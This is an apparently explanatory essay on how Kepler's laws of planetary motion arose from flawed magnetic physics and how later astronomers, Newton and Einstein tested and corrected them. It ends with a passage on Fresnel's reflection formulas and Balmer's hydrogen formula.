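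Kepler got something extra from this. The Sun should also twist the fibres slightly, since one pole is always trying to turn towards it. Near aphelion the twist is backwards and near perihelion it is forwards. The Sun is closer at perihelion, so the forward twist should win and the long axis of the orbit should creep slowly forwards. Astronomers already knew that it does. (They also knew that the planet spends longer near aphelion, which works the other way. The forward twist wins only if the twisting force falls off faster than 1/*r*².)

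### The trouble with the exact ellipse

All of this gives an orbit of roughly the right kind. Whether it gives an ellipse depends on how the pull on the fibres varies with distance, and a short calculation, which Kepler had no means of doing, shows how much. Let θ be the planet's angle around the Sun from perihelion. The fibres are at right angles to the long axis, so the share of their length that points along the line to the Sun is sin θ. Suppose that the planet's speed towards or away from the Sun is proportional to this share and to nothing else, with *K* a constant:

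d*r*/d*t* = *K* sin θ.

The area rule says that *r*² (dθ/d*t*) is another constant, *h*. Dividing one equation by the other gives

d*r*/dθ = (*K*/*h*) *r*² sin θ, and therefore 1/*r* = constant + (*K*/*h*) cos θ.

This is exactly the equation of an ellipse with the Sun at a focus. The mechanism can therefore produce the first law, provided the Sun acts on the fibres equally strongly at every distance.

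Magnets don't behave like that, and Kepler's couldn't. As Diagonal Argument notes, his scheme takes for granted that the force weakens with distance, because otherwise the attraction on one pole would always cancel the repulsion on the other. Kepler even appeals to the weakening, to explain why the planet's distance changes more slowly near aphelion than near perihelion. (The changing angle of the fibres already accounts for all of that difference.) If the net pull weakens as 1/*r*, like the Sun's push, the same calculation gives

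*r* = constant × exp(−(*K*/*h*) cos θ).

For an orbit like that of Mars, this curve is almost indistinguishable from a circle with the Sun off-centre, the orbit Kepler had spent years refuting. If the pull weakens any faster, the orbit is wider at the sides than the circle.

Kepler worked with sums of sines and argued that they gave the right result. According to Diagonal Argument, which follows Stephenson, parts of the demonstration needed special pleading. The Tufts lecture notes on *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* list other places where he struggled. His formula for the distance, *r* = *R*(1 + *e* cos β), uses the angle β at the centre of the orbit, where there is nothing, and it is hard to see why a force between the Sun and a planet should depend on it. He also had trouble explaining why the planet should come in from the circle along lines perpendicular to the long axis, which makes the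 orbit an ellipse rather than the puff-cheeked curve he had already rejected.

Kepler himself saw one of the worst problems, which was that the axis of the Earth, the only planet known to be a magnet, points the wrong way. The fibres have to be side-on to the Sun at perihelion, but the Earth passes perihelion within about two weeks of the December solstice, when its axis leans almost as directly away from the Sun as it ever does. The fibres can't lie along any other line in the Earth, because the daily rotation would swing them around. Kepler wrote that he would be satisfied if magnets showed that such a mechanism was possible, and added, "Concerning the details, however, I have my doubts." As a fallback, he suggested that a mind in the planet might steer it.

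Kepler was more confident about the orbit than about its cause. He told Fabricius that it was an ellipse, or differed from one by too little to notice. The problem that the Earth's axis posed for the fibres didn't shake his belief in the ellipse, though it should have if the fibres had been his reason for that belief.

### The third law: numbers first, densities afterwards

Kepler had been looking for a rule connecting the planets' periods to their distances since his first book, in 1596. His physics suggested one. A planet twice as far out has twice as far to travel, and the push on it is half as strong. If the planets are otherwise alike, it should move at half the speed and take four times as long:

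*T* ∝ *a*².

For Saturn, at 9.54 times the Earth's distance, that gives a period of 91 years. The real one is 29.5.

Kepler says that the rule that works came to him on 8 March 1618. He made a mistake in the calculation, rejected the idea, and returned to it on 15 May. In the passage, printed in English in INTERS's *Astronomy and Speculation into the Celestial Harmonies*, he says that the rule fitted Tycho's observations so well that he first thought he was dreaming and had included his conclusion among his premises. His worked example is Saturn, which has a period of thirty years. The cube root of 30 is a bit more than 3, the square of that is a bit more than 9, and Saturn's mean distance from the Sun is a bit more than nine times the Earth's.

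Kepler called his third law "absolutely certain and exact". He gave no argument for it at that point, though readers could check it against numbers elsewhere in the book. Tufts University describes it as a formula fitted to cases, unlike the first two laws, and the only cases were the six known planets. The fit was very good, with the largest discrepancy at Venus. The law also held for Jupiter's four known moons, but only to within about 30%.

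The explanation came afterwards, in the *Epitome of Copernican Astronomy*, a textbook that Kepler published in parts between 1618 and 1621. There he made a planet's period depend on four things:

period ∝ (length of path × quantity of matter) / (strength of the push × volume).

More matter means more resistance to being moved, a property for which Kepler introduced the word "inertia". More volume means that the planet soaks up more of the push. The path is proportional to *a* and the push to 1/*a*, and matter divided by volume is density, ρ, so the formula reduces to

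*T* ∝ *a*²ρ.

The *a*² is the rule that had failed. To turn it into the third law, *T* ∝ *a*^(3/2), the densities have to make up the difference exactly:

ρ ∝ 1/√*a*.

Kepler accepted this and supposed that God had chosen the densities accordingly. Nobody could measure the density of a planet in 1621, so the claim could not yet be tested. The table compares it with modern values, starting from the Earth's density. The fifth column shows the result of putting the measured density into Kepler's formula.

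| Planet | *a* (Earth = 1) | Density needed (g/cm³) | Measured density (g/cm³) | Period from Kepler's formula (years) | Actual period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 8.9 | 5.4 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Earth | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 6.5 | 11.9 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 1.8 | 0.69 | 11.4 | 29.5 |

Jupiter and Saturn are less dense than the Earth, as Kepler required, but the difference is far too large. Mercury should be much denser than the Earth, but it is slightly less dense. Uranus and Neptune, which he didn't know about, are both denser than Saturn.

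Kepler's physical explanation also made his third law less secure than it had been as a bare numerical rule. According to Tufts University, the third law is no longer strictly a law in Kepler's physics, since it holds only because of the densities the planets happen to have. By his formula, a ball of lead would take some fifty times as long to circle the Sun as a ball of cork at the same distance. The third law on its own correctly gives both the same period. Anyone who took the mechanism seriously would have wrongly expected the law to fail for a newly discovered planet whose density did not fit the pattern.

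### What the false physics was good for

Three of Kepler's most productive decisions came from his physics. He measured the orbits from the Sun itself because he thought only a body could move a planet. He gave up the equant partly because he saw no hope of finding a physical reason for a planet to move at a constant angular speed around an empty point. And he expected the Earth, like the other planets, to move faster when closer to the Sun, which led him to correct its orbit.

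These decisions required only the idea, which is true, that something in the Sun's body governs the planets and acts more strongly on nearer ones. They did not require magnetism, a species, or matter that tends towards rest. The parts of the physics that were false in detail contributed much less.

Kepler also wanted a physical cause for the way a planet's distance from the Sun changed. In chapter 39 he asks what a planet would have to do to follow a perfect circle with the Sun off-centre, without solid spheres to carry it. On his figures for Mars, the planet would have to come closer to the Sun by 4.3% of the circle's radius over the first 60° from aphelion, measured at the circle's centre, and by 5.0% over the last 60° before perihelion. He could find no natural cause for this difference, so he imagined a mind in the planet that steered by the apparent size of the Sun, which he reckoned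 at twenty arcminutes from Mars and three from Saturn. On the ellipse both figures are 4.6%. When the observations led him to those distances, he wrote that what had long tormented him was now evidence that he had found the truth.

It was weak evidence, because many causes can produce a regular oscillation. Kepler's sense of what was natural had also misled him before, when a physical argument led him to the egg-shaped orbit. Fabricius noticed from his own observations that this orbit brought Mars too close to the Sun at the sides, and he wrote to tell Kepler, who was working on its replacement. Kepler admits that Fabricius very nearly found the truth before him, and says that the physical causes behind the egg had gone up in smoke.

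Kepler gave conflicting accounts of whether observation or physical reasoning came first. At the end of chapter 56 he says that observations had confirmed distances he had found *a priori*. At the start of chapter 57 he says that he had established the libration by observations, not by *a priori* reasons, and that the physics could now proceed better than before. The second statement fits the order of events. He had considered this kind of oscillation earlier, but he adopted it because the circular and egg-shaped orbits had erred in opposite directions, and he brought in the fibres only after the distances were settled.

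Kepler's use of physics to support his laws was circular, as readers could see at the time. He wanted to show that his regularities were more than accidents of six planets and a few decades of data by deriving them from physical causes, but he had inferred those causes from the regularities. According to Tufts University's notes, the physics yielded almost nothing about the heavens that Kepler had not built into it. He tried to escape this circularity by using the same magnetic forces, from the Earth and the Sun together, to explain the Moon's irregular motion. This required extra assumptions, and his predictions for the Moon never came close to the accuracy of the observations.

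Kepler's triangulation supported the oval orbit and the distance formula independently of his theory of causes. He based the third law on a table of periods and distances, and it survived even though his physics had suggested a different rule.

Kepler had less evidence that the first two laws held for the other planets. He had derived the orbit of Mars from observations. For Venus, Jupiter and Saturn he instead assumed the ellipse and the area rule and then worked out the dimensions, mostly between 1614 and 1616. The predictions were good, but Tycho's data could not distinguish these ellipses from off-centre circles. The orbit of Venus, for example, is narrower than a circle by only about two parts in 100,000. In 1621 the reason to believe that Venus moves on an ellipse was that Mars does, and that the Sun presumably moves both planets in the same way.

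## How the laws fared without the fibres and under Newton, 1627–1915

Kepler left his physics out of the *Rudolphine Tables*, the 1627 book that astronomers used to predict the planets' motions. It contains numbers describing each orbit and a procedure for calculating a planet's position on a given date. Anyone could use it without believing that the Sun pushes the planets, or even that the Earth moves, since the same orbits work just as well in Tycho's system, where the Sun circles the Earth. According to Tufts University, most of Kepler's important readers soon discarded the physics. From then until Newton's *Principia* in 1687, astronomers had three laws and no agreed account of why they held. They accepted the ellipse quickly, made little use of the third law, and mostly rejected the area rule.

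### The tables and two transits

According to the University of Cambridge's *Tycho Brahe and Astronomical Tables*, Kepler's positions were generally about thirty times more accurate than those in earlier and competing tables, though astronomers didn't recognise this at once. Much of the remaining error came from Tycho's figure for the Sun's distance from the Earth, which Kepler had inherited and which was much too small. It spoiled Tycho's corrections to the Sun's observed position and made the Earth's orbit seem more eccentric than it is. Because astronomers observe the planets from the Earth, this error affected every orbit. Kepler had worked out that Tycho's figure was wrong, but he didn't recalculate the orbits.

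In 1629 Kepler announced that Mercury and Venus would both cross the face of the Sun in 1631, Mercury on 7 November. He died in 1630. Pierre Gassendi, a French priest and philosopher, watched for Mercury in Paris. According to the Observatoire de la Côte d'Azur's *P. Gassendi and the Mercury transit of 1631*, he projected an image of the Sun about 20 cm wide onto a screen in a dark room, and began two days early in case the prediction was off. When a small dark spot appeared, he took it for a sunspot. Its motion eventually convinced him that it was Mercury, but by then the assistant who was supposed to help him time the transit had left his post.

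Kepler's prediction was wrong by 13 arcminutes, according to Smith (2014), in *Philosophy 167*, the lecture course that the Tufts notes accompany. The tables of Philip Lansberg, a follower of Copernicus, were wrong by more than a degree, and those of Longomontanus by more than four. (The Observatoire de la Côte d'Azur has Mercury arriving nearly five hours before Kepler's time. At the speed Mercury crossed the Sun, that would be about half a degree, so the two figures disagree, but Kepler did best on either.)

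Smith calls this the turning point for the ellipse. After Gassendi published, nearly all serious astronomers used the ellipse, but almost none adopted the area rule. His observation couldn't really justify accepting one without the other, because it tested a single point of Mercury's orbit, and Kepler's prediction for that point depended on the ellipse, the area rule and his orbital numbers together. Smith defends the astronomers by arguing that they were taking a position until someone produced evidence against it, and that comprehensive evidence usually arrives a generation after scientists first accept a result.

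Kepler had also announced that after 1631 Venus would not cross the Sun again until 1761. Gingerich (2005) points out in *Credentialing Kepler* that Kepler's own tables predict a transit in 1639, but that the daily positions he worked out and published stopped at 1636. Jeremiah Horrox (now usually spelled Horrocks), a young astronomer living near Liverpool, realized less than two months beforehand that the transit was coming, while checking Lansberg's tables against Kepler's.

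Horrox, in *The Transit of Venus over the Sun*, describes watching the Sun's image on a six-inch paper circle for much of two days, with breaks for "business of the highest importance". When he came back at a quarter past three on the second afternoon, the clouds had cleared and Venus was just inside the Sun's edge, with half an hour left before sunset. He later calculated Venus's position from four sets of tables. The times below are from Posch and Kerschbaum (2005), *Kepler, Horrocks, Hevelius und der Venustransit von 1631*.

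| Tables | Error in the position of Venus | Error in the time of conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Reinhold, following Copernicus | 3°35′ | 2 days 5 hours |
| Longomontanus | 2°12′ | 1 day 8 hours |
| Lansberg | 1°07′ | 16½ hours |
| Kepler | 40′ | 9¾ hours |

Kepler's tables did best again, but Lansberg's error was less than twice as large, and bad tables can predict a single event well by chance. Horrox preferred Kepler's because he had found them better in daily use. The 40-arcminute error was only about 13 arcminutes as seen from the Sun, because Venus was so close to the Earth that any error in its position on its orbit appeared about three times as large from here.

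Horrox, the one astronomer then working hard to improve Kepler's system, attributed its errors to the orbital numbers and kept the laws. He reduced the eccentricity of the Earth's orbit from 0.01800 to 0.01735, raised that of Venus from 0.00692 to 0.00750, and slowed Venus by 18 arcminutes a century. He also kept Kepler's mechanism, and wrote that magnetic causes and the Sun's rotation moved the planets.

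Johannes Hevelius, who published Horrox's treatise in 1662, wrongly concluded in his notes to it that there had been no transit of Venus in 1631. Kepler's tables had put the 1639 conjunction about ten hours too early. Hevelius had no theory of how this error changed between dates, and he assumed that it had been the same in 1631. That would have moved the 1631 transit to the morning of 7 December, when Gassendi had been watching the Sun and had seen nothing. The transit did happen, but it ended before sunrise in Paris.

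Horrox also found a new use for the third law. Astronomers knew the planets' periods very accurately, from records going back to Ptolemy, but they had to infer the distances through a long chain of reasoning. Smith describes how Horrox's correction to the Earth's orbit brought Venus closer to the third law, which led him to treat the law as exact and calculate the distance from the period. Venus takes 0.61519 of a year to go round the Sun, and

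0.61519^(2/3) = 0.72333.

Kepler's figure for Venus's mean distance from the Sun was 0.72414 astronomical units, and the modern value is 0.72333. Horrox had used a law fitted to rough distances to correct one of those distances. He tried the same with Saturn, but the results were messy, and nobody at the time could have explained why.

### Why astronomers replaced the area rule

The area rule is awkward to use. As before, let *M* be the angle that grows uniformly with time from perihelion. Draw a circle around the ellipse, with the long diameter of the ellipse as its diameter, and move the planet onto this circle along a line perpendicular to that diameter. Let *E* be the angle of the resulting point at the centre, measured from perihelion. The area rule then becomes what astronomers now call Kepler's equation:

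*M* = *E* − *e* sin *E*.

Finding *M* from *E* takes one line. But an astronomer starts with a date, and therefore with *M*, and no ordinary algebraic or trigonometric formula gives *E* in return. The way round this is to guess *E* and keep improving the guess:

*E*(new) = *M* + *e* sin *E*(old).

Suppose an eighth of a Martian year has passed since perihelion, so that *M* = 45°. Starting from *E* = 45°, with *e* = 0.0935 and the correction converted to degrees, successive rounds give 48.79°, 49.03°, 49.045° and 49.046°. The third is already within four arcseconds of the answer. But in each round, astronomers had to look up a sine and multiply by hand, and they had to repeat the process for every planet and every date. Kepler supplied tables of approximate solutions, but according to Tufts University, the equation was still the greatest obstacle to using his planetary tables, and many astronomers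 tried to get around it.

Ismaël Boulliau, a French priest and astronomer, had a different objection. According to Smith, he was completely convinced of the ellipse but disliked Kepler's use of physics and thought that astronomy should be purely geometrical. Because the area rule had come out of that physics, he rejected this correct law along with the false mechanism.

In 1645 Boulliau derived the ellipse from uniform circular motion on the surface of a cone. Just before publication he realised that his scheme didn't match Kepler's results for Mars, so he used the area rule without telling his readers. Seth Ward, a professor at Oxford, then showed that the scheme amounted to putting an equant at the empty focus, the one where the Sun isn't. Ward liked this arrangement and wanted Boulliau's support for it. Boulliau knew that such an equant would not work, and he denied that his scheme was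 equivalent to one.

Its failure is small, as a comparison in Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 4* (2024) helps to show. Let ρ be the planet's distance from the empty focus. Its angular speed around the Sun is then

equant at the empty focus: dθ/d*t* = constant × ρ/*r*;

area rule: dθ/d*t* = constant × 1/*r*².

The first expression divided by the second is proportional to *r*ρ. On an ellipse, *r* + ρ = 2*a*, so *r*ρ varies only from *a*²(1 − *e*²) at perihelion and aphelion to *a*² at the ends of the short diameter. If the two rules agree at perihelion and aphelion, the equant makes Mars less than 1% too fast at the ends of the short diameter.

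If the rules instead share the same period, the directions they give for the planet from the Sun differ by at most about *e*²/4 radians. For Mars that is 7.4 arcminutes, the same error that had made Kepler give up the circle with an equant. An astronomer who adopted the ellipse but put an equant at its empty focus therefore kept nearly all of the error in direction.

The same quantity, *e*²/4, also measures how far a planet's position on an off-centre circle would be from its position on the ellipse if the planet obeyed the area rule on both.

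| Planet | Eccentricity | Largest difference in direction from the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.206 | 36′ |
| Venus | 0.007 | 2″ |
| Earth | 0.017 | 14″ |
| Mars | 0.093 | 7.4′ |
| Jupiter | 0.048 | 2.0′ |
| Saturn | 0.054 | 2.5′ |

These figures show why nobody could use Tycho's data to distinguish an ellipse from a circle for Venus, the Earth, Jupiter or Saturn, and could hardly use them to distinguish the area rule from an equant. Mercury should have been the best test, but it is visible only low in the twilight, where the air bends its light and observers had to apply uncertain corrections. It is also never in opposition, so nobody could build a vicarious hypothesis for it.

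In 1657 Boulliau published a correction to the equant. First, find where the equant would put the planet on the ellipse. Move that point outwards, perpendicular to the long diameter, until it reaches the surrounding circle, and draw a line to it from the empty focus. The planet belongs where this line crosses the ellipse. If φ is its angle at the empty focus, measured from perihelion, the construction amounts to

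tan φ = (*a*/*b*) tan *M*,

and since *a*/*b* is slightly more than 1, this gives very nearly

φ = *M* + (*e*²/4) sin 2*M*.

The added term is the one the simple equant lacked. The remaining difference from the area rule is less than two arcminutes for Mars, and adjusting *e* slightly removes most of it. The construction used no physical reasoning, and Tycho's data could not have shown that it was wrong.

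Others reached the same accuracy in their own ways. In England, Vincent Wing began in 1651 with an equant that moved back and forth about the empty focus. He found that this gave errors of up to five arcminutes, and by 1656 he had replaced it with a different correction. Thomas Streete used Boulliau's construction in his *Astronomia Carolina* of 1661, apparently without knowing it was Boulliau's, because he had learned it from a friend.

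All of them tested their rules on the 28 observations of Mars that Kepler had printed, because nobody had published the rest of Tycho's. Smith reports that Kepler's largest error was about five arcminutes, Streete's and Nicholas Mercator's were about four, and Boulliau did slightly better than Kepler overall. Mercator, a mathematician whose textbook Newton recommended, reviewed the competing rules in 1676. He rejected the simple equant and judged the area rule adequate but apparently not exact. He found that observations could not distinguish the area rule from Boulliau's construction. He then added his own rule, for a total of five, counting Wing's two. Kepler's rule took the most calculation, so an astronomer who chose by convenience would have picked one of the false rules.

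The third law did better among the few astronomers who used it. Streete, who had read Horrox, calculated the planets' distances from their periods. Smith calls the resulting distances spectacularly good. In 1669 John Flamsteed, later the first Astronomer Royal, judged Streete's numbers "the exactest of any extant". Streete's tables combined two of Kepler's laws with somebody else's speed rule, and astronomers used them well into the next century.

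The nineteenth-century historian of science William Whewell wrote that the third law, "as a formal rule, was complete in itself", apart from Kepler's speculations about forces. That describes how Streete used it. But it was unclear how widely the law held. The only evidence beyond the six planets was from Jupiter's four moons, which showed a 30% discrepancy. This came from the early measurements. By modern values, the ratio *a*³/*T*² for Io, the innermost of the four, agrees with that for Callisto, the outermost, to one part in a thousand. In 1630, however, a reader could equally well have supposed that the law was only roughly true for bodies that didn't orbit the Sun.

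### Newton's derivations

Newton read Streete, Wing and Mercator, and knew that several rules for a planet's speed fitted the observations about equally well. According to Smith, the main question that the *Principia* answers is which of these competing systems to prefer.

Its first proposition proves that the area rule holds for any force that always points to one centre. Florida State University's *Newton's approach to Kepler's area law* sets out the proof, which uses only triangles. Newton divides time into short, equal intervals. If no force acts on the planet, it moves in a straight line from A to B in the first interval and an equal distance further, to c, in the second. With the Sun at S, the triangles SAB and SBc have equal bases along that line and the same height, so they have equal areas.

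If the planet receives a sudden kick straight towards S at B, the kick shifts it parallel to BS during the second interval, so it arrives at a new point C instead of c. The triangles SBC and SBc share the side SB, and C and c are equally far from the line through S and B, so the triangles have equal areas. The planet therefore sweeps out the same area with the kick as without it. As the intervals become shorter, the kicks merge into a continuous pull and the broken path becomes a smooth curve.

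The strength of the pull doesn't matter, nor does the way it varies with distance. Only a sideways force could change the rate at which the line sweeps out area. If *f* is the sideways force on each unit of the planet's mass, then

d/d*t* (½ *r*² dθ/d*t*) = ½ *r* *f*.

Kepler had inferred the area rule from a sideways push. Under Newton's laws of motion, such a push would make the planet sweep out area faster and faster, so the area rule is evidence against the push. Newton also proved that a planet that sweeps out equal areas around the Sun must be responding to a force directed at the Sun. Boulliau's and Wing's rules gave predictions as good as Kepler's, but no simple force would produce the motions they described. Each rule would require small additional sideways forces that changed direction several times in every orbit.

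The shape of the orbit then fixes how the pull varies with distance. Write the ellipse as 1/*r* = (1 + *e* cos θ)/*l*, where *l* = *a*(1 − *e*²), and the area rule as *r*² dθ/d*t* = *h*. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d*r*/d*t* = (*he*/*l*) sin θ,

and differentiating again gives

d²*r*/d*t*² = (*h*²/*lr*²) *e* cos θ = *h*²/*r*³ − *h*²/(*lr*²).

The planet's acceleration along the line to the Sun is d²*r*/d*t*² − *r*(dθ/d*t*)². The second part allows for the curving of the path and equals *h*²/*r*³, so it cancels the first term above. What remains is

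acceleration towards the Sun = (*h*²/*l*) × 1/*r*².

An ellipse with the Sun at a focus, together with the area rule, therefore requires an inverse-square pull. MacTutor's *Planetary motion tackled kinematically* reaches the same result by another route and puts the constant in terms that astronomers can measure. Since *h* = 2π*ab*/*T* and *l* = *b*²/*a*,

*h*²/*l* = 4π²*a*³/*T*².

By the third law, 4π²*a*³/*T*² has the same value for every planet, so one formula gives the Sun's pull everywhere. At any distance, the Sun accelerates every planet equally, whatever the planet is made of, and the special densities that Kepler had needed become unnecessary.

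To go the other way, start with an inverse-square acceleration μ/*r*². Two quantities stay constant along the orbit. One is *h*, and the other is the energy per unit of mass, *W* = ½*v*² − μ/*r*. Replacing *v*² with (d*r*/d*t*)² + *h*²/*r*² and eliminating the time leaves an equation for the shape of the path, with the solution

*r* = (*h*²/μ)/(1 + *e* cos θ), where *e*² = 1 + 2*Wh*²/μ².

If *W* is negative, the orbit is an ellipse. If *W* is zero or positive, the body passes the Sun once on a parabola or hyperbola and never returns. Kepler's first law thus became one case of a wider rule, applying only when *W* is negative. MathPages' *On Derivations of Kepler's Laws* notes that Newton fully proved the step from orbit to force, but only asserted the step from force to orbit in his first edition. By the third edition he had added a fairly complete sketch of a proof.

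Newton's remark that Kepler had only guessed the ellipse comes from a 1686 letter to Edmond Halley. Robert Hooke was claiming credit for the inverse-square law, and Newton replied that Hooke had only guessed it too, whereas Newton had proved both the law and the ellipse. Tufts University connects the remark with Newton's contempt for the method of proposing a hypothesis and showing that it fits, since too many hypotheses can fit the same data, as the rival speed rules did.

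People started calling Kepler's rules "laws" only after the *Principia*. The earliest use identified in the Tufts notes is by Leibniz, in an essay that offered a Keplerian alternative to Newton's physics.

### How wrong the laws are

The simplest of Newton's corrections is to the third law. The Sun pulls on the planet, but the planet also pulls on the Sun. Let *M* now stand for the mass of the Sun, *m* for that of the planet and *G* for the gravitational constant. The planet accelerates towards the Sun at *GM*/*r*², and the Sun towards the planet at *Gm*/*r*². The distance between them therefore changes as if the planet alone were accelerating, at *G*(*M* + *m*)/*r*². Setting this equal to the earlier expression, 4π²*a*³/*T*² × 1/*r*², gives

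*T*² = 4π²*a*³/*G*(*M* + *m*).

At the same distance from the Sun, a heavier planet orbits slightly faster. Jupiter has 1/1,047 of the Sun's mass, so its period is shorter than a speck of dust's would be by one part in about 2,095, or about two days out of 4,333. For the Earth the difference is 47 seconds.

Kepler was wrong to call the third law exact, but he could not have detected even the two-day correction to Jupiter's period, because he knew the periods much better than the distances. The correction would have appeared to him as a distance 0.03% greater than the law implies, and his distance for Jupiter was wrong by 0.05%, according to Tufts University.

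The planets also pull on one another. Newton estimated that when Jupiter passes Saturn, its pull on Saturn is about 1/211 of the Sun's. In a letter of 1625, Kepler had written that Jupiter, Saturn and Mars had an irregularity that would take centuries of observation to analyse, and he suspected that the planets might be disturbing one another. Jupiter's pull had also made Horrox's work on Saturn messy. According to Smith, Newton proclaimed the interaction of Jupiter and Saturn before there was any evidence for it.

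Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the details in 1785. Five orbits of Jupiter take 59.3 years and two of Saturn take 58.9, so the planets keep meeting at nearly the same places, and their small pulls on each other add up instead of cancelling. Over a cycle of about 900 years, Saturn runs ahead of its average motion and then behind it by up to about 0.8°, more than twenty times the error of Tycho's best observations. With nine centuries of data, Kepler would have seen that no fixed ellipse fits Saturn's orbit.

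The laws held up well for planets that Kepler had never heard of. William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, at 19.2 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. The third law gives a period of 84 years, which is correct. (Kepler's formula with the densities gives 85, because Uranus happens to have almost exactly the density that he would have required. For Neptune the same formula gives 269 years, and the real period is 165. Anyone who had tested Kepler's physics on Uranus alone would have thought it confirmed.)

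### Duhem's objection

Newton said he had derived universal gravitation from the phenomena, including Kepler's laws. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that he could not have. If every body attracts every other, the planets disturb one another and none moves exactly as Kepler said. The theory contradicts the laws Newton supposedly derived it from, so it can't be a generalisation of them. Duhem concluded that physicists do not build theories by induction from observed laws and can test a theory only as a whole, by its consequences.

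His logic is correct as long as the premises are exact. But Newton had taken care to prove approximate versions of his theorems. If a planet sweeps out *nearly* equal areas in equal times, the force on it points *nearly* at the Sun. He had a similar result for the strength of the pull. Suppose that it falls off as 1/*r*^(2+δ), with δ a small number. The orbit then fails to close, and on each circuit its perihelion moves forward by about

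180° × δ.

If the perihelia stay almost still, then δ is almost zero. An argument from approximate premises to an approximate conclusion still holds when its premises turn out to be inexact. Duhem does have a point about the further claim that the inverse-square law is exact and applies to every pair of bodies, because Kepler's laws are not enough evidence for it. Newton needed other evidence, such as the motion of the Moon and the success of later calculations.

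The contradiction also did no harm to Kepler's laws in practice, because Newton's theory gives the size of their errors. Notes from Tufts University distinguish an idealisation, which would be exact if some secondary effect were absent, from a mere approximation. According to the notes, even very good data reveal little about which kind a law is. Before 1687, Kepler's area rule and Boulliau's construction were both mere approximations. Newton's theory made the area rule an idealisation, while Boulliau's construction remained a useful trick.

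### Mercury's 43 arcseconds

Once astronomers could calculate how far the planets should depart from Kepler's laws, they could look for departures that the calculation did not explain. The first major success came with Uranus, which by the 1840s had strayed from its predicted path even after astronomers allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each attributed the discrepancy to an unknown planet, and in 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of Le Verrier's predicted position.

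Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. Its perihelion moves forward by about 575 arcseconds a century relative to the stars. In modern figures, the pull of Venus accounts for about 278 of these, Jupiter for 154, the Earth for 90 and the remaining planets for 10. These add up to 532, leaving 43 unexplained. Le Verrier put the unexplained part at 38 in 1859, and the American astronomer Simon Newcomb raised it to 43 in 1882.

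An astronomer who had only Kepler's laws would have found nothing odd in Mercury's orbit. Kepler's tables already allowed for a slow turning of each orbit's long axis, so the astronomer would have treated Mercury's 575 arcseconds per century as one more number to fit to the data. The 43 arcseconds became evidence only because Newton's theory accounted for the other 532.

Le Verrier tried the explanation that had worked for Uranus and proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for the planet, which they named Vulcan, for decades and never confirmed it. In 1894 Asaph Hall tried changing the law instead. Mercury makes 415 orbits in a century, so the unexplained motion is 0.104 arcseconds per orbit, and by Newton's theorem about perihelia

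δ = 0.104″/180° = 0.00000016.

Hall therefore suggested that gravity falls off as the distance to the power 2.00000016. This fitted Mercury's motion but would also have altered the Moon's, and Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's orbit soon ruled it out.

In November 1915 Albert Einstein calculated the motion of Mercury from his new theory of gravity, general relativity. In this theory, the perihelion of a light planet moves forward on every orbit by

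6π*GM*/[*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)] radians,

where *c* is the speed of light. For Mercury, this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 per century. For the Earth it comes to less than 4, which helps explain why the trouble had shown up at Mercury first. Hall had chosen his exponent to produce the 43 arcseconds. Einstein's formula has no number that he could have adjusted, since astronomers and physicists had already measured everything in it for other reasons.

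## Other laws that outlived their explanations or failed, and what philosophers concluded

By 1915 physicists had explained Kepler's laws first with magnetism, then with a force of attraction, and then with curved spacetime, but had changed the laws only slightly. Whether that is typical depends on what happened to other compact laws, including the ones that failed.

### Fresnel's equations without the ether

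When light hits a pane of glass, some of it bounces off. In 1823 the French physicist Augustin Fresnel worked out how much, by treating light as a sideways vibration of the ether, an elastic substance that he supposed to fill all space. Let α be the angle between the incoming ray and the perpendicular to the surface, and β the same angle for the ray inside the glass. If the incoming wave has amplitude 1, the reflected wave has amplitude

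−sin(α − β)/sin(α + β) for light vibrating parallel to the surface,

tan(α − β)/tan(α + β) for light vibrating in the plane that contains the rays.

Brightness is the square of amplitude. For light hitting ordinary glass head-on, both formulas give a reflection of 4%. When α + β = 90°, which for glass happens at α of about 56°, the second formula gives no reflection, because the tangent in its denominator becomes infinite.

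Physicists later gave up the ether and adopted James Clerk Maxwell's theory, in which light is a wave of electric and magnetic fields. They kept both formulas exactly, and for the first it is easy to see why. Call the reflected amplitude *p* and the amplitude inside the glass *q*, and let *n* be the refractive index, so that sin α = *n* sin β. Fresnel assumed that the ether on the two sides of the surface moves together, and that no energy disappears:

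1 + *p* = *q*,

(1 − *p*²) cos α = *n* *q*² cos β.

(The *n* comes from his further assumption that ether is denser inside glass.) Dividing the second equation by the first gives

(1 − *p*) cos α = *n* *q* cos β,

and Fresnel's first formula follows by algebra. In Maxwell's theory, 1 + *p* = *q* means that the electric field along the surface is the same on both sides, and the last equation means the same for the magnetic field. These are the same two equations about different things.

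The ether theory never supported the second formula very well. Fresnel derived the formula by matching only the ether's motion along the surface. If the ether is an elastic solid, its motion at right angles to the surface has to match too, or a gap would open. When George Green included this condition in the 1830s, he recovered the first formula but not the second. Kepler's fibres had the same problem, since they gave an ellipse only if the magnets behaved differently from real ones.

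### Balmer's formula without the orbits

Glowing hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp wavelengths. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the four that astronomers and physicists knew best:

λ = *B* *n*²/(*n*² − 4), with *B* = 364.56 nanometres and *n* = 3, 4, 5, 6.

This gives 656.21, 486.08, 434.00 and 410.13 nanometres. Anders Ångström had measured 656.21, 486.07, 434.01 and 410.12. Balmer had no mechanism to offer. He then learned of further lines in the ultraviolet, and those fitted with *n* = 7 and upwards. The Swedish physicist Johannes Rydberg put the formula in a more general form,

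1/λ = *R*(1/*m*² − 1/*n*²),

in which Balmer's lines are the case *m* = 2. Friedrich Paschen later found the lines for *m* = 3 in the infrared, and Theodore Lyman those for *m* = 1 in the far ultraviolet.

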